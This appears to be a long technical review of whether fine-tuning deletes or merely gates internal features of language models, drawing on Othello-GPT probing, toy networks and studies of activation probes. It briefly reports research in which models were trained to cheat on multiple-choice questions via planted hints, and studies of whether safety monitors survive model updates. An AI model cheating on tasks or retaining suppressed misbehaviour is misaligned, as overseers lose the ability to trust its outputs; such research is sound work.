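# Whether Fine-Tuning Removes or Only Gates the World-Model Features of Language Models

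## What does it mean to remove a feature, and what does it mean to gate it?

A language model is trained in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. This produces the base model. In fine-tuning, also called post-training, developers train the base model further on something narrower, such as worked examples, people's preferences or rewards for correct solutions. Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour sharply, but its effect on the representations built during pretraining is less obvious. A representation that no longer shows in the output may be gone, or it may still be there but unused.

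Board games are a simple case of the problem. A small model trained only on lists of moves, such as Othello-GPT, learns to encode the position on the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) call such an encoding a world model, meaning an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. If developers then train the model on a changed rule, its moves change, but what happens to the encoded board is an open question.

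The answer matters in practice because suppressed behaviour can come back. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, then trained the cheating away. They found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning often left such behaviour easy to reactivate. The answer also matters for tools built on the base model, such as detectors that read its internal activity for signs of a harmful request. These tools keep working after fine-tuning only if the features they read are still there, in roughly the same place.

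### The residual stream, features and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and single moves in a game record, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum:

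new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

This accumulating vector is called the residual stream. In the Othello models of Chawla and colleagues, it is 512 numbers long and passes through eight layers. A final step then converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so whatever layer 2 adds is still present at layer 8 unless a layer in between cancels it, even if nothing has used it. The readout is the computation that turns this represented information into an output. A network can therefore lose the readout while keeping the representation.

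A network's weights are the numbers that training changes, and they stay fixed once training ends. The network uses them to compute activations, which are numbers that differ from input to input. The residual stream consists of activations.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, which is how 512 numbers could hold facts about a board. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) dates the popular form of the hypothesis to 2022. If "this square holds an enemy disc" is a feature, the activations extend further along some direction when the square does hold one. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant, so that pushing the activations along its direction changes the model's behaviour. A direction that the rest of the model doesn't use would then not count as a feature,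 and the definition alone would settle half of the question of whether fine-tuning removes features or gates them. A looser definition is more useful here: a feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, whether or not the output depends on it.

The standard tool for finding features is the linear probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes how to train one by recording a layer's activations for a few hundred inputs with known labels, then fitting an ordinary linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. The trained probe has weights w and an offset b, and its score for an activation vector x is w·x + b. Only movement along w changes the score, so the probe cannot detect changes at right angles to w.

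A probe is a classifier separate from the model, so its success shows only that a property can be decoded from the model's activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether the model uses that information, a question early work had largely skipped. The activations may encode a property that does not affect the output.

### Pretraining and the kinds of fine-tuning

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides the training after pretraining into several kinds.

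Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but replaces the training data with a smaller, chosen set. This set contains questions with good answers for a chat model, and might contain games played under a changed rule for a board-game model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and more efficient method, leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones.

Preference tuning starts from human judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a second network.

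In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the human judge. It checks whether the code compiles or the sum is correct and returns a reward, such as +1 or −1. One common algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that did better than the rest.

All of these methods score outputs. None of them normally includes a term for whether the activations still encode what they used to encode, so the survival or loss of an old feature is a side effect. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, make this exact for a simplified model in which the features stay fixed and only a linear readout learns. The signal that drives the first step of fine-tuning is then

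p_ft(y | x) − p_pre(y | x),

the probability of next token y after context x in the new data, minus its probability in the old. Where the two distributions agree, there is nothing to push on. Where they differ, a change to the readout is enough to start closing the gap.

### Othello: the board and its two rules

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are dark on one side and light on the other. Play starts with four discs in the middle. A player must place a new disc so that a straight, unbroken line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. Every opponent's disc on such a line then flips. A player with no legal move passes. The player with more discs of their colour showing at the end wins.

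Chawla and colleagues define a family of such games by a starting board, a validation rule and an update rule. The board state is the contents of each square at a given moment. The validation rule takes a board state and returns the legal moves, which in ordinary Othello are the empty squares from which a player can trap a line of the opponent's pieces. The update rule takes a board state and a move and returns the next board state, including any flipped pieces. A list of moves doesn't explicitly contain the board states or the rules, so working out which squares are legal on turn 30 from the moves alone requires applying the update rule 29 times and then the validation rule once.

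The variants change different combinations of Othello's starting position, its rule for legal moves, and what happens to trapped discs. NoMidFlip keeps the starting position and the rule for legal moves but flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. DelFlank lets players move next to any disc of their own colour, deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and starts from a different position.

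The board state, the validation rule and the update rule can also fail separately inside a model. A fine-tuned network might encode every disc correctly but no longer apply the trapping test to them. It might apply the test correctly to a board it has updated by the wrong rule. Or it might represent no board at all and produce plausible moves from statistics about which moves tend to follow others. Asking whether the network kept its world model is therefore too coarse unless one specifies which of these is meant.

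### Four things that can happen to a feature

Suppose the base model encodes some feature and its output depends on it. After fine-tuning, the feature can be in one of four conditions:

- Present and used. The activations encode it and the output still depends on it.
- Unread. The activations encode it, but the output no longer depends on it.
- Dormant. The activations do not encode it on the current inputs, but the weights can still compute it under another input or an intervention.
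- Removed. The weights can no longer compute it, and the model would have to learn it again at about the original cost.

A gated feature is either unread or dormant. A feature has been removed when having learned it before no longer gives the network a head start in relearning it. Removal cannot mean that the feature will never return, because a network that learned something once can generally learn it again.

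Whether a feature is dormant or removed depends on the weights, but a probe reads only activations. Chawla and colleagues found something close to dormancy in a model trained on ordinary Othello and DelFlank together. On DelFlank games, probes read the DelFlank board with high accuracy. But some move sequences are legal in both games, and past about a dozen moves, such a sequence is almost certain to have come from the Othello half of the training data. On those sequences, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 was only 67% accurate, against about 99% for the Othello probe. Adding a vector that pushed layer 2 toward "this is DelFlank" raised the 67% to 77%. The recovery was partial, and no fine-tuning was involved, but the weights could clearly produce more of the DelFlank board than the unmodified activations showed.

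A frozen probe, fitted to the base model and applied unchanged to its successor, may also miss a feature that has only moved. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen safety probes after various updates and scored them by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). After LoRA-type fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared.

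However, a feature can move without breaking its probe. Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in successors of four base models, while the old probe's AUC on the main test set rose or fell by no more than 0.027. The two results are compatible because fragility depends heavily on the property being probed. In Duan's tests, probes for private information suffered large drops 57% of the time, compared with 8% for probes contrasting unsafe requests with harmless lookalikes.

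More complex methods have the same weakness. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity stayed above 0.96 for the raw activations but fell as low as 0.557 when the same activations were passed through a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of features learned from the pretrained model. The paper takes this as evidence of hidden rewriting, but the similarity could also fall because the dictionary no longer fits the fine-tuned model.

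### A toy example

A network with one hidden value is enough to show how gating and removal can look identical. Let s be +1 if a certain square is playable and −1 if it is not, each half of the time. The earlier weights compute s from the moves and store it as an activation h. The output is the probability of a move on that square:

p = sigmoid(4h), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In the base model h = s, so p is 0.982 when the square is playable and 0.018 when it is not. If we then fine-tune the model on games in which nobody moves there, it learns to always give the square a low probability. At least three different networks produce this behaviour.

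In case A, training sets the readout weight from 4 to 0 and adds a bias of −4, so the output is sigmoid(0·h − 4) = 0.018 for every board. The activation h still equals s, so a probe can still decode playability with 100% accuracy. The feature is present but unused, and resetting the weight and bias restores the old behaviour.

In case B, training adds a context switch g, which is 1 in the old kind of game and 0 in the new. The activation becomes h = g·s. Multiplying by zero would leave the output at sigmoid(0) = 0.5, so the switch must also add the offset, giving p = sigmoid(4h − 4(1 − g)). With g = 0 this is again 0.018. A probe trained on the new games gets h = 0 for every input, so its accuracy is 50%. But the feature is only dormant, since the weights that compute s are intact. Setting g to 1 restores the outputs of 0.982 and 0.018 without retraining.

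In case C, training overwrites the weights that compute s, so that h is 0 whatever the board, and adds the bias of −4. The output is 0.018 and the probe scores 50%. Taking away the bias raises the output to 0.5 for playable and unplayable squares alike. The feature has been removed, and only relearning can restore it.

| | Base model | Case A: unread | Case B: dormant | Case C: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
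| Output, square playable | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Output, square not playable | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Probe accuracy on new games | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| What restores the old behaviour | – | Resetting the readout | Flipping the switch | Relearning |

The three fine-tuned networks behave the same way on the new games. We can use the probe to identify case A, but not to distinguish case B from case C. Finding an input that flips the switch would show that a network is case B, but failing to find one, even after a long search, would not show that it is case C.

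An earlier version of Case A appears in an appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which constructs a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a probe reads both perfectly. Both have a readout weight of zero, so the output comes entirely from a third unit that holds the full sum. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) generalises the point by splitting a language model into a backbone, which produces the hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns them into output. Changing the decoder alone can bring the information the output reveals about a sensitive fact close to zero, but the lower bound on what the hidden representations retain depends only on the backbone.

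The same training objective can lead to either outcome, depending on which weights are free to change and how fast. With a target of 0 and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the toy network's first update has an average magnitude of 0.50 for the bias and 0.48 for the readout weight, and changing these moves the network toward case A. The gradient with respect to h has a magnitude of 4p, or 3.93 when the square is playable, and it backpropagates directly to the weights that compute s.

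In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) varied this in a small trained network that compresses 16 features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs all 16. They trained it to output almost nothing for one target feature while still reconstructing the rest. At first they froze the encoder, which computes the hidden numbers, so the target's representation was guaranteed to survive. After this training, the target's output distinguished inputs with the feature from inputs without it no better than guessing (AUC 0.505). Restoring the output's original bias, a single number, raised the AUC to 0.815. The output unit turns negative scores into zero, and training had pushed the target's score below zero, but the feature still raised that score in all 100 networks.

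They also tried a cruder repair, replacing the clipped score with its absolute value. The output grew, but the AUC fell to 0.159 because the repaired unit responded more strongly when the feature was absent. A larger output therefore does not prove that the feature has been recovered. The restored output has to distinguish inputs with the feature from inputs without it, and the repair itself must not supply the answer.

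When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn as fast as the rest of the network, the result looked much more like case C. The size of the target's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023, a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the bias did not help. Part of the damage came from training the other 15 outputs, which could weaken the target even when no loss was applied to its own output. But predictors more flexible than a linear probe still detected some residue of the feature, and Samanta and colleagues therefore warn that "probe failure does not certify absence of information".

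## What do board-game models learn before any fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can only remove what a model learned in pretraining, so we first need to know how much of Othello a base model has learned. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the original Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that predicts the next move in a game. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model started from random weights, and nothing in its input indicated that B4 is next to C4, or even that the squares form a board.

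Li and colleagues trained one copy of their model on championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which both players pick legal moves at random. Random play involves no strategy, so the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. The copy trained on synthetic games had an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

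Memorisation can't explain this. Every Othello game opens with one of four moves. Li and colleagues trained a new model without any games that opened with C5, which withheld a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%.

To look for the board inside the model, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer, not much better than their rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small two-layer networks, got the error down to 1.7%. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself instead of extracting it from the model's activations. This worry is limited by the fact that nonlinear probes applied to the untrained network's activations, for the same kind of games, still had an error rate of about 26%.

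Li and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board. To change a disc from white to black, for example, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit at each layer from the middle of the network onwards, since later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They then checked the model's top predictions against the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game leads to such a board, so the model must have been working out the legal moves from the edited representation.

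### A linear board, from the point of view of the player to move

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained model but labelled discs "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. "Mine" is the colour of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes classified squares with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% with the colour labels.

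A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc is then

c = m·t, where +1 means black and −1 means white.

A linear probe can read whether a piece belongs to the player to move (m) and whose turn it is (t), but it can only add these values. With each value coded as ±1, the piece's colour (c) is the product of m and t. On black's turns m equals c, and on white's turns it is the opposite of c, so over a whole game m alone gives almost no information about colour. Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe because it can multiply the two values. The same problem can arise when probing a fine-tuned model, where the wrong labels can make an almost perfectly encoded board look mostly absent.

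With linear directions in hand, editing the board became much simpler. To turn a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction v for that square to the residual stream x at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the gradient-descent method. Erasing a disc by pushing its square towards "empty" cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

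They also found directions for the discs that the latest move flipped, which the update rule determines. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model's predictions depend on this information too.

### Other models, and chess

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not consistently help and often hurt performance.

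Yuan and Søgaard's seven models replicate Othello-GPT's legal play more convincingly than its representation of the board. To compare two models' representations, they learned a linear map from one model's final hidden layer to the other's and measured how closely the mapped activations matched. Cosine similarity on synthetic games ranged from about 73% to 97%, which they read as strong support for a shared representation of the board. But this method compares the models only with one another, not with the true board. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their top predictions on synthetic games were illegal. They may well have learned similar things, but probably not a complete and correct representation of the board.

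Chess-playing language models also encode the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites Karvonen's 2024 study of these models among the evidence that linear probes can read their board state. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that in later chess experiments, editing the encoded pieces shifted the move probabilities predictably.

### A bag of heuristics

None of this explains how the model works out the board from a list of moves. Othello-GPT can't replay the game as a person would, flipping discs after every move, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Once the last layers have computed the board after move 29, the early layers at move 30 can't use the result. Nanda and colleagues note that replaying a whole game this way would take about 60 layers, and the model has eight.

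Researchers who reverse-engineered OthelloGPT in 2024 concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are usually right and together give a good estimate. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, a neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0) pushes the model's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Because the turn has now passed to the other player, "theirs" means the colour that just moved, so the rule amounts to a guess about which discs have flipped. The rule doesn't take into account who owned B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct its errors.

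The heuristics view is compatible with the probing results, because an encoded board counts as a world model however the network computes it. But the view changes what we should expect from fine-tuning, because if many separate rules produce the board, there may be no single module to switch off or delete. Fine-tuning could damage the rules for one corner and leave the rest of the board as accurate as before.

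### Where the rule for legal moves sits

Once the model has a representation of the board, it still has to apply the validation rule to find the legal moves. Singh and colleagues located much of this step in particular neurons.

For each MLP neuron, a small decision tree was trained to predict the neuron's activation from the true board, the last move and the discs it flipped. Each tree is a short list of if-then conditions, so if it predicts the activation well, a readable rule describes the neuron's behavior. In layer 5, trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond when a particular pattern of discs makes a particular move legal. Such neurons are mostly in layers 5 and 6, while layers 0 to 4 mainly compute a representation of the board.

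Singh and colleagues tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each square, they chose two patterns that each make a move there legal. They set the neurons for the first pattern to zero, then compared positions where only the first pattern was present with positions where only the second was. On the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the first pattern and 0.76% of cases with the second.

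The tenfold difference shows that the neurons are fairly specific, but the 7.7% figure shows that much of the rule is implemented elsewhere in the model. In most cases the model still gave the move a substantial probability after losing the neurons that supposedly detect it, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis misses other mechanisms.

Some of the missing mechanisms may bypass the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the board first became fully correct with the layer at which the legal moves did. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes became correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of them are playable, so a simpler test can be enough to find the legal moves. The board still mattered, since editing it after move 30 cut the errors from 1.99 to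 0.11.

Cao and colleagues studied what happens inside the model after an illegal move. They sorted violations into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that would have been legal only for the opponent. They then replaced one move in real games with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the activations after layer 5. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94. When also classifying the kind of violation, they were 78% accurate.

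A second detector needed no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measured the distance between the model's activations at one move and the next, and compared it with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. This distance tended to be smaller for illegal moves. The detector reached an AUC of about 0.68, or 0.75 when Cao and colleagues measured the distance with a sparse autoencoder.

Probes can decode the legality of the last move from the model's activations, but it is not yet known whether the model uses this information. Every training game was legal, so the model had no reason to learn whether the last move broke a rule. The probes could be detecting a side effect, such as the absence of the usual flips. Cao and colleagues leave the causal test to future work. It would push the activations towards "illegal" and check how the output changes. The model also does not always play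 legally. When Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling its own moves, 885 were legal throughout.

### The challenge from inductive bias

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that models can predict legal moves almost perfectly without having learned the board in the sense that matters. In their view, a model that has really learned a world model should fall back on it when it learns something new from a few examples. The tendency of a learner to generalise in one way rather than another is its inductive bias, and they call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it looks only at behaviour. For Othello it works as follows:

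1. Collect many short openings that use the same moves in different orders. Some orders lead to the same board and others don't, so a model can't pass by checking which moves occurred.
2. Give every distinct board a random label, 0 or 1. Openings that reach the same board always get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples, and record its answers on other openings.
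4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Take pairs of openings and count how often the copies give both the same answer.

There is no correct answer for a board that wasn't among the examples, so the test measures consistency. Two scores come out of it:

R-IB = P(same answer | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

Vafa and colleagues rescaled R-IB and D-IB so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. R-IB is low if the model treats one board as several, and D-IB is low if it treats different boards as the same. They tested a transformer, two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM) and two newer alternatives to the transformer (Mamba and Mamba-2), each with and without pretraining on Othello moves.

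| | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The pretrained transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time. But pretraining did not improve its R-IB, and it lowered D-IB in all five designs.

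Two different boards can have exactly the same legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues suspected that pretrained models group boards by their legal moves, a grouping they call a next-token partition. To check, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same moves and 0.625 on pairs with different moves, and the other four designs showed the same gap. This means the models have more trouble telling two boards apart when their legal moves are the same.

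Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on a mistaken board frequently matched those on the true one. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to work out the next moves. The published results for this test are for Mamba models, so they aren't direct evidence of how well a transformer would do.

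### Weighing the challenge against the probes

Linear probes and edits show that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it to choose moves. The inductive bias probe shows that a model learning an unrelated task from 100 examples doesn't reliably organise what it learns around the board. These findings mostly address different questions, so both can be true of one network. The residual stream also carries information about the moves themselves, and a new readout may use that instead.

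The random labels make the test even harder. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, but a network that encodes the board accurately will represent them with similar activations, and so tend to predict the same label for both. A low D-IB therefore doesn't show that the difference between the boards is missing from the activations.

Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They trained the same models on three natural questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. On that question, the pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate, against 75.4% for a transformer without pretraining. Pretraining helped all five model designs on all three questions. One would expect this if pretraining had left the models with usable information about the discs.

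Vafa and colleagues say that models with better inductive bias scores transfer better to these questions, but they report only the size of the correlation, not its sign. Recalculating it from the scores of all ten models, trained and untrained, gives about −0.96 for accuracy on the question about edge squares, which means that models with better scores did worse. Much of this correlation comes from one outlier, the untrained RNN, but it stays negative without that model. I would therefore put little weight on these scores as a guide to what a model can do with the board.

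Per-square accuracy also makes the encoded board look more complete than it is. If a probe gets 99.6% of squares right and its errors are independent, it will get all 64 squares right on only about 77% of boards (0.996^64), and the other 23% will have at least one wrong square. Real errors probably cluster, so the true share of fully correct boards may be higher.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planetary orbits. Their transformer predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it to predict forces, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to the training set-up. The original model split each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens were close in space. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates,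 added noise during training and restricted the model to the most recent positions, their transformer learned to represent forces. They didn't study Othello, but their result suggests that fairly small choices in pretraining can determine whether a world model forms.

### Why a claim of loss needs a baseline

Fine-tuning can't remove a feature that the base model never fully learned. Even in Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found that their board probes become less accurate towards the end of the game, and they couldn't tell whether the model fails to compute the late board or doesn't need it. Someone who first probed the model after fine-tuning, and only at late positions, might wrongly attribute the low accuracy to fine-tuning. They might make the same mistake if a fine-tuned model confused boards with the same legal moves, since the pretrained models that Vafa and colleagues studied already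 did so.

The baseline also has to come from the same base model as the fine-tuned model. Before any fine-tuning, the copy of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on championship games had a nonlinear probe error of 9.4% at its best layer, compared with 1.7% for the copy trained on synthetic games. An error of 9% after fine-tuning would therefore mean serious damage to the synthetic copy but none to the championship copy.

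## How can a removed feature be told from an unused one?

With a baseline from the right base model, we can use five main tests to ask what fine-tuning did to a feature. From weakest to strongest, they are reading the activations with the old probe, reading them with a new probe, pushing them along the probe's direction, swapping activations or layers between models, and timing how quickly the model relearns the feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a similar scale. A claim that a feature can be decoded ranks near the bottom, and an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions ranks near the top.

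### Frozen probes

If a frozen probe stays accurate on the fine-tuned model, the feature is still present in roughly the old direction. If its accuracy falls, the feature may be gone or may only have moved.

Tsatsos's experiment shows how far a direction can turn before a frozen probe loses accuracy. It used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe to separate the two kinds of prompt and applied it unchanged to two successors. One was a reasoning model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 of its samples. The other was the developer's own chat model. The harmfulness direction runs from the mean activation for safe prompts to the mean for unsafe ones.

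| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUC of old probe | Chat: rotation | Chat: AUC of old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.938 |

Despite these rotations, the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

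A little trigonometry makes this less surprising. Let d be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in units of their spread. If both classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, a probe that still points the old way keeps a separation of

d_kept = d · cos θ.

After a turn of 30 degrees, the probe keeps 87% of the separation, because cos 30° is 0.87. For two normal distributions whose means are d standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Near 0.9, the AUC changes slowly with d. In the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to d ≈ 2.09. A turn of 35.1 degrees would reduce d to about 1.71 and the AUC to 0.886. The old probe's measured AUC was 0.897.

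In all four distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of its separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angle. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lay in directions the probe doesn't read. The chat models showed no consistent pattern.

Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction and directions unrelated to safety by comparable amounts. Tsatsos tested this with 38 control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". A large angle between a feature's old and new directions is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning has damaged the feature.

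It is less clear what feature survived. A classifier given only the text of the prompts had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench its AUC was 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes on the base models. Those probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Tsatsos didn't measure how the models behaved, so the experiment shows that the feature was present but not that the models used it.

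Frozen probes often fail after fine-tuning, as Duan's tests showed, but the kind of update matters a great deal. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, caused large drops in only 1% to 3% of Duan's tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and training a model to refuse.

Duan also found a way to check whether a feature has moved without training a new probe. The method fits a map from the updated model's activations back to the base model's, using the same unlabelled prompts in both, and then applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 failures that needed repair, meaning that it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the results worse. Because the map is fitted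 without labels, it can't learn the feature itself, so its success is good evidence that the feature had only moved.

### Refitted probes

A refitted probe is a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model, so it can detect a feature that is now encoded differently. If it succeeds where the frozen probe fails, the information is still in the activations. If both fail, the feature is either missing on those inputs or encoded in a form that neither probe can read.

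Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared the two kinds of probe while a model underwent reinforcement learning on code. Their prompts paired several names with tasks, added distracting text, and asked for the task that went with one of the names. They tested whether the probes could read the right task from the residual stream at the end of the question.

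| | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Refitted probe | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding that half of the damage was movement and the other half was forgetting. A new linear probe may miss information that has become harder to read without disappearing. The paper is also inconsistent about the remaining loss, since another of its analyses of the same kind of training shows no trend in the accuracy of refitted probes.

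Shi and colleagues give a simple case in which a linear probe fails on a feature that is present. Suppose a model stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

The best linear readout explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. But a readout that takes the positive part of h for f₁ and the positive part of −h for f₂ is wrong only when both features are 1, so it recovers them almost perfectly if both are rare. A more flexible probe can find such features, but it might be computing them itself, as with the nonlinear Othello probes.

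Sparse autoencoders are a poor substitute for linear probes here. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained one for each layer of a 12-layer chess model. Their best probe on autoencoder features recovered the board only about as well as a linear probe on layer 3 of the model. Most did worse than a linear probe on the model's input embeddings, which come before any layer has processed the moves. A feature that seems to be missing from a sparse autoencoder may therefore be easy to find in the raw activations.

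### The floor under a probe's score

A probe's accuracy means little until we know what someone could predict without the computation in question. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this amount the floor. The ceiling is what the full input makes predictable, and the gap between the two is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

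For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. To find the floor, Garg trained classifiers on simple summaries of the moves that don't account for which discs flip. Classifiers given only the move number and the position of the square reached an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for chance. The richest summary also included who had played on the square and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would be if discs never flipped. Classifiers given this summary reached about 0.80.

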